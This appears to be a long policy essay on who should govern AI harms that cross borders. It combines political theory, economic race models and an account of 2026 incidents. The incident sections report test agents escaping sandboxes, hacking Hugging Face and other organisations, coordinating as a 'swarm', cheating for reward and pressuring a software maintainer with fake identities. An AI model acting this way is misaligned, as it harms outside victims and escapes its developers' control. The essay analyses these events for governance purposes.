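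Terry Macdonald, another political theorist, interprets the all-affected principle in a way that relies less on states. Macdonald begins with the institutions that already exercise power across borders, including companies, charities and certification schemes, and asks where affected people could gain real influence over them. Fung and Gray explain that on this account people near a mine or plantation may take part directly in regulating the company, bypassing a government that serves the company better than it serves them. The test is whether an arrangement gives people power to act together "on terms that are inclusive of affected individuals".

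For the patient in D, a place in a group that writes security standards might be worth more than a seat on the developer's advisory panel if the developer doesn't want to change its plans. This version is practical because it doesn't require a world parliament. But it gives up much political equality, since influence depends on which institutions exist and who has the time and money to take part in them. Macdonald accepts that it is not an ideal of justice.

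### The case for national electorates

Stilz objects to global democracy mainly because it would weaken self-determination. On this view, people govern themselves when the decisions that bind them reflect commitments they share with fellow members. One vote among seven billion gives nobody control, and outsiders' votes can override what a community cares about. Whether the Navajo Nation teaches only in English matters to textbook sellers and English teachers elsewhere, but Stilz thinks the Navajo alone should decide. A country's decision to keep AI out of its own schools is similar.

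The best reply is that communities may decide for themselves only within the bounds of justice to others, a limit Stilz accepts. Permitting a release that arms criminals abroad is very different from choosing a school language. The people abroad also have a claim to run their own lives, and Warren points out that people in one country can experience a democratic decision made in another as domination.

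Another objection appeals to special duties between compatriots. Citizens pay for each other's schools and hospitals, and Song argues that this solidarity makes people willing to compromise and to support redistribution. A government that gave foreigners' interests the same weight as its citizens' would undermine that solidarity. But special duties mainly justify giving more help to one's own people, and they do not justify seriously harming others to make one's own people safer or richer. Parents may likewise pay for their own child's lessons but may not steal the money from a neighbour. A state could therefore spend its AI safety budget on protecting its own hospitals first and still be wrong to let its companies endanger hospitals elsewhere.

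National legislatures are also more accountable. Song argues that representatives need to know whom they answer to, which is impossible if the electorate changes with each decision. Voters need information and a reason to take part, and turnout is highest in very small countries such as Malta. Theuns argues in *Pluralist Democracy and Non-Ideal Democratic Legitimacy* that citizens could not hold a global democracy to account at all. Defenders of global democracy can cite research by Mathias Koenig-Archibugi suggesting that a large population does not prevent democracy. Song reports this research but objects that one index behind such studies rates Switzerland as fully democratic from the 1840s, more than a century before Swiss women could vote nationally.

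A stronger reply is that accountability to the wrong people does not help the patient in D. A legislature that follows its voters closely will neglect foreigners if its voters do. Goodin's permanent higher tier would also avoid constantly changing electorates, but it would not solve the problem of distance.

Finally, powerful states might dominate a global body. Song fears that a world state would help a dominant power project its force and relabel its violence as policing. Erman and Furendal's warning about concentrated control suggests the reply that a few states and companies already dominate AI without such a body, so it should be compared with the present situation. That reply only partly succeeds, because a captured institution can be worse than none if it makes domination look lawful. The body's voting rules would therefore matter a great deal.

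Equal votes would not guarantee fair results either. Stilz imagines Peruvian factories whose smoke drifts into Bolivia. If the two countries voted together, 30 million Peruvians could outvote 10 million Bolivians and keep polluting. A commission that heard both sides but gave neither a vote might protect the Bolivians better. With AI, the developers' home countries would be the minority, because the United States and China have only about a fifth of the world's people. The rest of the world could outvote them, but that majority would include many people who, like the programmer in D, want the technology released.

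### A duty not to harm, and a duty to give a vote

Stilz separates two duties that the all-affected principle tends to merge. The first requires decision-makers to weigh outsiders' important interests fairly. The second requires them to give outsiders influence over the decision. Stilz observes that almost every moral view includes the first duty, even those that recognise only duties not to harm. Miller similarly holds that affected outsiders can usually demand "due consideration", but can demand a place in the deciding body only in a narrow range of cases. International law also includes a version of the duty not to harm.

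*Defining the demos* bases its answer to the boundary problem on this distinction. It argues that any group may govern itself, however arbitrary its membership, but "should be prohibited from imposing negative externalities on outsiders". In Arrhenius's referendum, the Mexicans would not need a vote, because this prohibition would already rule out the border test.

There are also options between consideration and a vote. Song describes several:

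- treaties in which states limit what they do to each other;
- foreign representatives who may speak in a legislature but not vote, as Miller has proposed;
- legislatures that exchange a few members, perhaps with votes on certain issues;
- forums of randomly chosen citizens from the countries involved.

Song admits that the speaking and exchange schemes could become token gestures by powerful states. Even so, A's legislature could hear from D's health ministry before voting on the release, and this would not require a global electorate.

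If the duty not to harm is enough, the argument for a transnational body is much weaker, because a state could meet that duty through its own law, as California does to a modest extent with SB 53. Critics of national governance could then object that states fail to protect foreigners, but not that foreigners lack a vote.

The duty not to harm is clearest when everyone can recognise a breach, as with fallout over a Mexican town. An open-weight release creates a risk instead, and someone has to decide how much of it the patient in D should bear. *Defining the demos* allows that democracy may require a wider franchise when injuries cannot be avoided. This case comes close, because A can rule out all misuse of the published model only by forbidding the release, which would also deprive the programmer of a useful tool. The patient and the programmer may want opposite things, and A's legislators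 do not need either one's vote.

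## Whether a state that regulates for itself does too little

Legislators in country A don't need votes from country D, but they may still protect people there as a side effect of protecting people in A. A simple economic model shows how much protection D would get if A acted only out of self-interest. The model treats the harm in D as an externality, a cost that falls on people who have no part in the decision that causes it.

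### The basic result

Suppose only A has AI developers, and its government chooses a level of care, x. Care means anything that makes an accident less likely, such as testing, security or delay. Each unit of care costs A the equivalent of 5 units of harm. Expected harm to the whole world, including A, is 100e^(−x), so it is 100 if A takes no care and falls by about 63 per cent with each further unit.

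The best level of care for the world minimizes the sum of the cost of care and the remaining harm, 5x + 100e^(−x). At that level, a little more care costs as much as the harm it prevents, so 5 = 100e^(−x) and x = ln 20, or about 3.0. Care then costs about 15 and the remaining harm is 5, for a total of about 20.

Now suppose A counts only the harm to its own people, who suffer a share s of the total. It minimises 5x + 100s·e^(−x). If s is 0.2, A stops where 5 = 20e^(−x), which gives x = ln 4, or about 1.4. It spends 7 on care and leaves harm of 25, so the world's total cost is 32. A's own costs are 12 (7 for care and 5 for harm at home), which is less than the 16 it would have borne by doing what was best for the world.

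| Share of harm at home (s) | Care A chooses | Harm left | World's total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 3.0 | 5 | 20 |
| 0.4 | 2.1 | 12.5 | 23 |
| 0.2 | 1.4 | 25 | 32 |
| 0.1 | 0.7 | 50 | 53 |
| 0.05 | 0 | 100 | 100 |

The harm left is 5/s, whatever the size of the hazard. If the hazard were 10,000 instead of 100, A would choose care of 6.0, while the best level for the world would be 7.6. A's choice would still leave harm of 25, compared with 5 at the best level. A selfish state therefore takes much more care with a more dangerous technology, and here removes 99.75 per cent of the harm, but it still leaves five times as much harm as the best level of care would.

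The formula stops working when s is very small. With a hazard of 100, A takes no care at all if s is 0.05 or less. The ratio depends on the shape of the harm curve. If harm were 100/(1 + x), the harm left would be about 2.2 times the best level instead of five times, and it would grow with the hazard. But on any curve where care reduces harm, a state that counts less of the harm never takes more care.

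Governments may also care somewhat about foreigners. If A gave an injury abroad a quarter of the weight of an injury at home, it would act as if s were 0.4, which would halve the remaining harm to 12.5.

This model fits misalignment best, because nobody wants the accident and the same fault can hurt people anywhere. It also fits a government's decision to allow an open-weight release that criminals could use, and s may be especially low if those criminals mostly attack foreign targets. It fits military AI badly, because a state at war may see injuring some foreigners as a benefit. In that case, the model applies only to harm to people the state did not mean to hit.

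### How several states' efforts combine

Safety from AI accidents is partly a public good, meaning a benefit open to everyone that one person's use does not reduce. Economists once assumed the amount of a public good was the sum of what each person contributed. Hirshleifer's *From weakest-link to best-shot* (1983) described two other possibilities. Under the weakest-link rule, the smallest contribution sets the amount everyone gets, as when neighbours each build one section of a flood wall. Under the best-shot rule, the largest contribution sets it. Barrett's *Why cooperate?* applies the same division to states and treats mutual restraint, where states agree not to do something, as a separate problem.

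In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025) find all three patterns in AI. Common standards for safety assessment need contributions from many countries. Basic monitoring is a weakest-link problem, since unsafe development anywhere could endanger everyone. A breakthrough in formal verification, which uses mathematics to prove that software meets its specification, would need only one successful team.

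People are most tempted to leave the work to others under the best-shot rule and least tempted under the weakest-link rule, where contributing less may lower their own protection. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) confirmed this pattern in experiments and noted that people free-ride far less than traditional theory predicts. But a willing state can't fix a weakest-link problem alone if another state is unable or unwilling to do its part.

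A hypothetical example shows how much one careless state can matter. Five states develop AI. One has a 10 per cent chance of a serious accident each year, and the other four have a 1 per cent chance each. If the accidents are independent, the chance of at least one in a given year is 1 − 0.90 × 0.99⁴, or 13.5 per cent. If the four careful states halve their own risks, this falls to 11.8 per cent. If they instead help the fifth state to reach 1 per cent, it falls to 4.9 per cent. Even if the four eliminated their own risks, the fifth state's 10 per cent risk would remain.

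Each state adds some risk, so this is not a pure weakest-link problem, but the four would clearly do better to spend any additional money abroad. That is hard to do if the careless state is also the most powerful one. Criminal use is closer to a pure weakest-link problem, because gangs can choose where they work and which models they use.

Companies can also lead a state to regulate too little. *AI regulation* (Lancieri, 2025) describes governments that compete through their AI rules while companies try to influence them. In its model, a company that moves to escape strict rules can share some of its gains with the place that takes it in, which encourages some places to keep their rules weak. Strict countries may respond by forming clubs with harmonised rules, though conflicting interests push them towards isolation.

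The threat of companies leaving may be exaggerated. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) reports OpenAI's warning that development will move to countries with little oversight. But it disputes that safety rules must slow a country down, and calls the idea that Chinese AI is a "wild west" largely a myth. If so, governments may be weakening their rules to match China, which has not weakened its own.

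### Why rivals cut corners

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) distinguishes harm to outsiders from two other reasons for taking too little care, impatience and the contest for a prize. The contest can make developers careless even when a disaster would ruin all of them.

Much of the later work on AI races builds on the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Several teams, which can represent states, compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works properly. If the AI works, the winner gets 1 and every other team gets 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams.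 If the AI fails, everyone gets 0.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, and all n teams choose the same safety level, q. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount d raises its chance of winning by d/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth qe, so the team gains dqe/µ. But it would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and those wins are now riskier, which lowers its expected payoff by d/n. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss, at q = µ/(en). The probability of disaster is therefore 1 − µ/(en), or zero if µ is at least en.

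When µ and e are both 1, the risk is 50 per cent with two teams and 80 per cent with five. If enmity (e) falls to 0.5, the risk disappears with two teams and falls to 60 per cent with five. A higher µ also lowers the risk, because skill then matters more and a team gains less by cutting corners.

Knowledge can make the race more dangerous. If each of the two teams learns its own capability, the risk rises from 50 to 67 per cent. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* later found that teams compete less when they learn they are far apart, but cut more corners when they learn they are close.

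The race model fits misalignment in the most advanced systems, and it fits military AI when governments care mainly about being ahead. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) represents this concern by defining a state's security as its own capability minus a multiple of its rival's. Under that definition, both states reduce safety work to the minimum if it slows progress. The model explains little about criminals, who can use a finished system without having raced to build one. It also omits countries without a team, although a disaster could ruin them too.

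### When rivals would rather stop

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), written for the US research organisation RAND, examines when two countries could escape the race. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can replace human thinking in most economic and military tasks. In the paper's model, each country develops AGI either at a baseline pace or faster, with less attention to risk. The first to succeed receives a payoff of A and the second receives B. If either country accelerates, both suffer a loss, c. A country that keeps to the baseline while its rival accelerates has a probability p, below one half, of coming first.

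A country that accelerates against a careful rival gains (0.5 − p)(A − B). If coming first is worth 10 (A), coming second is worth 2 (B) and p is 0.25, the gain is 2. If c is 1, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each accelerates whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither did. If c is 3, each country prefers to be careful as long as its rival is careful too, but will accelerate if it expects its rival to. The countries could then agree to be careful, but they could also end up in a race.

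The cost c in this model includes only the damage the two countries bear themselves. If most of the damage fell elsewhere, c could drop from 3 to 1 and the prisoner's dilemma would return, even with the same total damage. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that a country able to push risks onto others might choose differently. In a version with repeated decisions, they find that cooperation is easier if careful development brings large benefits in the meantime and AGI is unlikely to arrive soon. Countries must also be able to detect cheating. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) adds risks that build up over time, including misuse and proliferation, and finds that these could also create conditions for cooperation.

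Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, estimate how bad a disaster must look before a moratorium on superintelligence serves a state's own interests. They assume that racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. For two evenly matched states, with a winner-takes-all prize and little doubt that the technology is possible, their formulas imply that a state should pause alongside a pausing rival if it considers losing control at least 1.6 times as bad as winning would be good. To pause while the rival races, it would have to consider losing control nearly nine times as bad as winning would be good. Between those figures, a state should pause only if it trusts its rival to pause too.

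Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see loss of control as harmful, and cite expert statements, opinion polls and new safety institutes. This is weak evidence, because signing a declaration is much easier for a government than giving up a lead. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reports a contrary result, in which players race however large the shared catastrophe would be. The disagreement probably depends on whether a state can make its own ruin less likely by holding back. A state that expects its rival to cause the same disaster anyway has little reason to stop.

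Two models by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh show that rivals' choices depend heavily on what they can see. Fudenberg and Koh write about companies but suggest that the results may apply to the United States and China. In the first model, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), each developer wants to stop once the risk is high, provided that its rival stops too. If each can see immediately that the other has stopped, both stop by a definite point. If detection is too slow, or if each thinks it too likely that the other will never stop, they may race until disaster is certain. The heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic described similar preferences in January 2026, when both said they would favour a pause if every competitor joined.

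The second, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), models developers who can slow down and speed up again while safety research advances at a steady rate. When the hazard is low, the only stable outcome is a race. At moderate levels both racing and restraint are stable, and at high levels racing is no longer stable. If racing raises both companies' profits by 10 per cent a year and safety advances half as fast as the companies can, the model implies that both lose by restraining themselves unless the yearly risk of disaster exceeds 5 per cent. A 4 per cent risk would not slow them, because they count only their own lost profits. This is the same externality as before, but here it remains even if the companies trust each other completely.

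Even a working agreement may not last. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between a leading country and a follower six months behind. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a country that secretly resumes development can catch up sooner, and its rival has less time to respond. More monitoring can compensate until it costs more than the agreement is worth to either side. In Gan's main example, this happens after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the pause to 31.8 months, and doubling it makes the pause impossible from the start. Gan assumed the national payoffs, so these figures illustrate the mechanism and are not forecasts.

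Gan also finds that national rules can backfire if the other country keeps racing. A monthly limit on risk lowers the leading country's chance of causing a catastrophe but raises the chance of one worldwide. It slows the leader late in the race, when the follower can catch up at a dangerous stage. The basic model above assumed that more care in A always makes the world safer, which may be false if A has a rival.

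### How far self-interest can close the gap

The best reply to the externality argument is that a state facing its own destruction has reason to be careful even if it has no concern for foreigners. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that if superintelligence is powerful enough to justify a race, the race is also dangerous enough that a state trying to survive should prefer cooperation. In the basic model, such a state faces an enormous hazard. If the United States, with about 4 per cent of the world's people, suffered 4 per cent of a hazard of 10,000, self-interest alone would lead it to take enough care to remove nearly 99 per cent of the harm. The remaining harm would still be 25 times the best level.

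The reply is much weaker for harms a state can expect to escape. A government has little selfish reason to restrict the export of a surveillance system it would never allow at home, or to protect people near its military targets abroad.

Another reply is that very few states host leading developers, so very few need to agree. Blomquist and colleagues suggest that such states may form a "privileged group", with enough resources and enough to gain to provide safety whether or not others contribute. In the race model, having two teams instead of five cuts the risk from 80 to 50 per cent. But an agreement between the United States and China would solve only the problem between them, unless they had some reason to count harm to people elsewhere. If harm fell in proportion to population and the two states chose their level of care jointly, counting only harm to their own citizens, s would be about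 0.2, their share of the world's population. The harm left would then be about five times the best level.

Other countries could give A that reason by compensating it. In the first example, moving from A's preferred level of care to the level that is best for the world costs A about 4 and saves everyone else 16. Compensation worth any amount between those two would leave both sides better off, whether it came as money, market access or help with something else A wants. But each country abroad would prefer the others to provide it, and A could exaggerate its costs or threaten to be careless to get more. Compensation also conflicts with the duty not to harm, since the patient in D would be compensating A for not endangering them.

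All these calculations depend on s, which nobody has measured. It must differ between a chatbot sold mainly at home and a weapon used only abroad, and it could change whenever a company enters a new market. The incident reports that American state laws require won't show it.

The models also treat each government as a single decision-maker with consistent aims. Roussel and colleagues note that a US administration faces a presidential election every four years, which may lead it to choose policies that are bad for the country in the long run. Such a government could take even less care than the basic model predicts. Other governments may take more care, as California did when it left a geographic limit out of SB 53 without any selfish need to, though this probably had little downside for the state.

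## AI systems that acted outside their developers' intentions

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Neither OpenAI nor a customer had told them to. This and several similar incidents that summer are the closest real counterparts to the country D case, in which an agent wiped a clinic's records, though nobody has reported an injury from the real incidents.

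### OpenAI and Hugging Face

OpenAI (2026) first described the case in a statement on July 21. The agents were taking a hacking test that OpenAI runs to find out how dangerous its models could be. The company had turned off the filters that normally stop its models from attempting dangerous hacking and confined the agents to an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the open internet. The agents got out and searched for the test's answers on other organisations' computers.

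On August 26, OpenAI published a fuller account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). It attributes most of the activity to a research model that the company never meant to release. Over several days, the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one, and obtained a limited amount of private data. Agents that were supposed to work separately had found a way to exchange messages, and some called themselves a "swarm". Others refused to join, and one wrote that the break-in was "clearly unethical". The effort did not raise the agents' scores, because most agents already had the answer that OpenAI's grading software was checking for.

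The incident was misalignment even under a narrow definition. OpenAI blames several habits, including cheating to earn a reward and persisting with tasks that seemed impossible. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other during the incident.

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first and announced it on July 16 in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), before anyone had publicly connected it to OpenAI. The company found no evidence of tampering with its public models, which developers in many countries download. OpenAI says its monitoring flagged unusual activity on July 19 and that it linked the activity to the intrusion the next day. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the state's later complaint contradicts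 this account, alleging that OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it.

OpenAI had missed earlier signs. One of its teams saw an agent using the internet without permission in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in July did not understand how serious this was, and testing resumed. OpenAI also had software that monitors agents' written reasoning, but was not running it on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.

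OpenAI seems to have misjudged the risk in this case, and indifference to outsiders doesn't explain the failure well. The same agents gained administrator access to one of the company's own research clusters, so it had selfish reasons to stop them. It later paused some of its training, and its largest planned training run of this type was still on hold in late August. The economic models in the previous section assume that a developer or state knows the risk and chooses how much care to take, so they leave out this kind of mistake, which even a government that cared equally about everyone could make.

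### Anthropic's three cases

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to review 141,006 of its own test runs. It found six in which a model had gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on July 30, 2026, describes incidents at three organisations, the earliest in April.

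In each test, the model had to break into a fictional target. Its instructions said it had no internet access, but it did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that supplied the test environment. In the first case, a fictional company shared its name with a real website's domain, and the model reached a database with several hundred rows of the real company's data. In the second, the model published a harmful software package that 15 real systems downloaded and ran within about an hour. One of them belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from it to go further into that company's systems. In the third, the model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one.

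The model that published the package had no information about the security company, which became a victim because its scanner automatically installed new packages to check them. Such an accident could happen in any country, and neither the developer nor its government could predict which one.

The models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in its written reasoning that they were real and carried on. Claude Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the package would be wrong on the real internet, then concluded that it was in a simulation. A newer research model stopped. Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models were pursuing their assigned task with false information. This is a reasonable description of the models' aims, but their actions were still unintended, and the false information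 doesn't fully explain why Opus 4.7 continued.

A regulation requiring companies to check that test systems are offline would probably have prevented Anthropic's cases, but it might not have stopped OpenAI's agents, which broke through existing restrictions.

Anthropic found the incidents on July 24 and notified the affected organisations on July 27, but it was still trying to reach the third when it published. Neither of the two it had reached by July 30 had noticed the intrusion, so without the review at least those two might never have learned of it.

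### A government's own test

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar problem in the same month. It had deliberately given agents internet access and disabled the developers' filters against hacking, to measure the most the models could do. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of one hacking challenge with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 accounted for 17 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for two.

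In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and used fake identities to pressure the maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but warned that in several cases the outcome had depended on human vigilance.

In this case, a British public body ran American models. American regulation could have made the models less likely to deceive people, but only Britain could control how its institute ran the test. Even perfect regulation in the country where a model is developed leaves some responsibility with the country where someone runs it.

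### How common this is

Unsanctioned actions occurred in about 8 per cent of AISI's runs, and unauthorised access in about one in 23,500 of the runs Anthropic reviewed. These figures measure different behaviours under different conditions, and neither estimates the risk from an agent in ordinary use. Most of AISI's cases came from one agent's sustained activity, and the setup made some tasks appear impossible to complete within the rules. OpenAI later found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure in the Hugging Face test could fall more than 100-fold with the instructions and software used in its public ChatGPT product. If that holds elsewhere, the main danger for now is inside laboratories, where outsiders have the least visibility.

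Lowenstein Sandler, a US law firm, concluded after the first two disclosures that they did not establish an industry pattern but showed that the risk was no longer hypothetical. *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed two further incidents on August 4, the day AISI's findings became public, and that in one of them a model broke into a real website. According to California's complaint, OpenAI had told the state by November that it had lost control of agents in testing more than 80 times.

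The known total therefore grew a great deal once companies searched their records and a state asked questions. Some of the 80 may never have affected anyone outside OpenAI. A developer that has reported nothing may have had no incidents, or may not have looked. The known damage is limited and consists mostly of stolen credentials and data, so these cases are poor evidence of how serious a future accident could be.

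### Where the victims were

Neither company's statements give the victims' countries. NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue* describes Hugging Face as based in New York, which would make the best-known case mainly one of an American company harming another. OpenAI says the agents took credentials from Hugging Face servers in four regions, but does not name the regions. It also found that the agents had used four accounts on four other services during the incident. Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026) identifies one further victim as a customer of Modal Labs, a cloud company, but does not give the customer's location.

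The clearest evidence of harm abroad comes from California's complaint. Stanciuc reports that it lists an earlier incident involving a German site, DseWiki, and alleges that agents took data from Australian government websites. OpenAI has also warned dozens of other organisations that its agents entered their systems, and in some cases the agents reached employees' names, birth dates and addresses. If the complaint is right, the harm crossed borders, and the public learned more about this from a court filing in San Francisco than from the companies' original statements.

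### Safeguards in other languages

The testers in all these cases had switched off some of the usual safeguards. Even when safeguards are on, people abroad benefit fully only if the safeguards also work in languages other than English. A developer could meet a safety rule with tests in English and still sell an agent that is easier to use for fraud in Swahili. Users who rely on an agent's answers are more exposed to this weakness than victims of a network intrusion, which can hurt people whatever language they speak.

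AI safety institutes from several countries have jointly tested agents for such problems. In one exercise, Singapore's institute led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK's led the work on cybersecurity. The Singapore-led part tested two models as agents in nine languages, examining how safely the agents behaved and how well models could judge agents' behaviour. That ability to judge has become more important because OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face breach relies heavily on automated monitoring. A monitor that works poorly in one language would protect that language's speakers less, even if the law gave them equal protection.

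The institutes mainly wanted to improve their methods and treated the models' scores as secondary. The exercise therefore shows how regulators could check whether protection extends across populations, but it doesn't establish how much protection differs between them.

### The American response

Hugging Face first made requests of OpenAI instead of suing. The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive asked for the agents' full records, so that researchers could study them, and for $100 million worth of computing power. At that point OpenAI had agreed to neither, but it published a technical report in August. The research groups METR and Redwood Research published an independent investigation the same day.

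Fifteen states also jointly demanded answers from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, went further and subpoenaed the company in September. According to the later complaint, OpenAI responded mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted documents.

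The nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) filed the first lawsuit on September 29. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that the suit accuses OpenAI of breaking California's computer crime law. The suit also relies on a state law, in force since January 2026, that prevents defendants who developed or used an AI system from escaping liability by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. This removes what might otherwise be an AI company's most obvious defence. The suit asks the court to stop OpenAI's agents from hacking again (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). OpenAI says the suit is completely without merit.

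California itself sued on November 16. The state accuses OpenAI of misleading people about its testing and of creating a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with the public's safety or rights. It wants a court to prohibit further harm, make OpenAI surrender profits, and impose fines of $2,500 per violation. If a court counted 80 losses of control as one violation each, the fines would total only $200,000, though it could count violations quite differently. OpenAI objects that the suit singles it out over a problem every major laboratory faces.

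Both of California's claims rest on general law, not SB 53. That act covers a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury, so its lack of a geographic limit did little to help victims who had lost only data.

California's suit is evidence against the claim that the developer's home government will ignore people abroad. The state sued about four months after the breach and mentioned German and Australian sites in its complaint. An order to contain tests properly would protect a server in Melbourne as well as one in San Francisco. But the main victim was American, so nobody can tell whether the state would have sued over the foreign incidents alone.

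### The European inquiry

The European Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models on August 2, a few weeks after the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI and Anthropic gave it documents voluntarily, but the office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), which draws on a report by the broadcaster Euronews. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, confirmed in October that requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models, but didn't name the two companies. The requests covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models, and asked whether models run in environments they can't break out of.

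The Commission also asked whether the breaches had affected any organisations based in the EU. It still had to ask this about three months after the companies' announcements, which shows how little a foreign regulator may know about harm in its own territory. The complaint's reference to DseWiki suggests that OpenAI's agents affected at least one European site, although in a different incident.

The main legal dispute is whether the AI Act's research exemptions put both companies' tests outside the Commission's authority, as some lawyers argue. Their argument is strongest for the model behind most of the Hugging Face breach, because OpenAI never intended to sell it. The opposing argument is that the Act requires companies with the strongest models to identify and limit the dangers those models create, and that an escape during internal research may show that a company failed to do so. This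 argument seems more persuasive for a model already on sale in Europe.

If the exemption covers these tests, the EU can regulate the products a company sells but not the experiments that caused this damage. If it doesn't, European officials could influence safety in California laboratories, which would also benefit people in countries with no AI law.

*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg report that formal cases could open in December 2026 or January 2027. The Commission said only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. It can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its yearly sales, which for a large developer could far exceed California's penalties. A small country could not threaten such fines as credibly.

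### A victim outside both

Suppose the organisation that Anthropic had not yet reached was a small web-hosting firm in Kenya. It would first have to find out about the intrusion, which its own security might miss, as happened at the other two organisations. It also could not learn that it was a victim from a public statement that withheld the victims' names. National cybersecurity agencies could help only a little. ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (2026), an advisory from Thailand's computer emergency team, relayed OpenAI's account of its own incident, but the team depended on what the company had chosen to disclose. The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) is an entry on the Anthropic case in a public database of AI incidents, which may help researchers but does not give the firm a remedy.

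Once the firm knew, it could ask Anthropic for help. Anthropic says it is working to repair the damage with the two organisations it reached. The firm could also sue in California. Its position would be better than LASST's in one respect, because an agent had entered the firm's own systems. The law that stops defendants from blaming the AI would apply to Anthropic too. But the firm would need an American lawyer and evidence held mostly by Anthropic and Irregular, and it would probably spend more on the case than it could recover for a few hundred rows of stolen data.

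Kenya's government could investigate but could not search an office in San Francisco. Australia would have more influence because it is a richer market, and its government could raise the alleged taking of its data directly with OpenAI or the US government. Neither country could use the AI Office's powers, and when the Commission asked about victims, it asked about organisations in the EU.

The Kenyan firm would still gain from safer testing, whether the companies improved it voluntarily or a court or regulator forced them to, but it would have no control over the terms. For example, if California settled with OpenAI in return for a payment to the state and a promise to protect Californians, the firm could not reject the deal.

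## Criminal and terrorist use across borders

After the 2026 test incidents, OpenAI and Anthropic identified themselves and contacted victims. But criminals who use AI hide their identities, and some live in countries that won't arrest them. A victim abroad may therefore have a strong legal claim but no defendant they can identify or reach.

### Four recorded cases

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a criminal who used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, to steal data from organisations in several countries and threaten to publish it. The campaign may have affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. The agent helped break into networks, sorted the stolen files and analysed victims' finances to set each ransom. Ransom demands ranged from $75,000 to $500,000 in Bitcoin. Even if all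 17 organisations had paid $500,000, the total would be under 1 per cent of the $1 billion in damage that counts as catastrophic under California's SB 53.

Anthropic does not name the criminal's country or the victims' countries. Its reconstruction of the criminal's instructions includes a request to communicate in Russian, which hints at the criminal's language but not their location. Some of the stolen documents fell under US arms export rules, so at least one victim was probably American.

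The same report describes a person in the UK who used Claude to develop ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The seller apparently could not have written the program without Claude, and sold versions of it on criminal forums for $400 to $1,200. Buyers could have used it against people anywhere.

The other two cases are frauds run from Cambodia. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a network that posed as a dating agency to cheat young men in Indonesia, partly through an automated chatbot. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) covers a group that used ChatGPT to carry out investment, romance and gambling scams and to impersonate the police.

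| Case | Offender | AI provider | Victims | Money | Reported response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data extortion | Country unknown | US | At least 17 organisations in several countries | Demands of $75,000 to $500,000; payments unknown | Accounts banned |
| Ransomware sales | UK | US | Unknown | Sold for $400 to $1,200; losses unknown | Account banned |
| Dating scam | Cambodia | US | Young men in Indonesia | Losses unknown | Accounts banned |
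| Mixed scams | Cambodia | US | Unknown | Losses unknown | Operation disrupted; leads shared with authorities |

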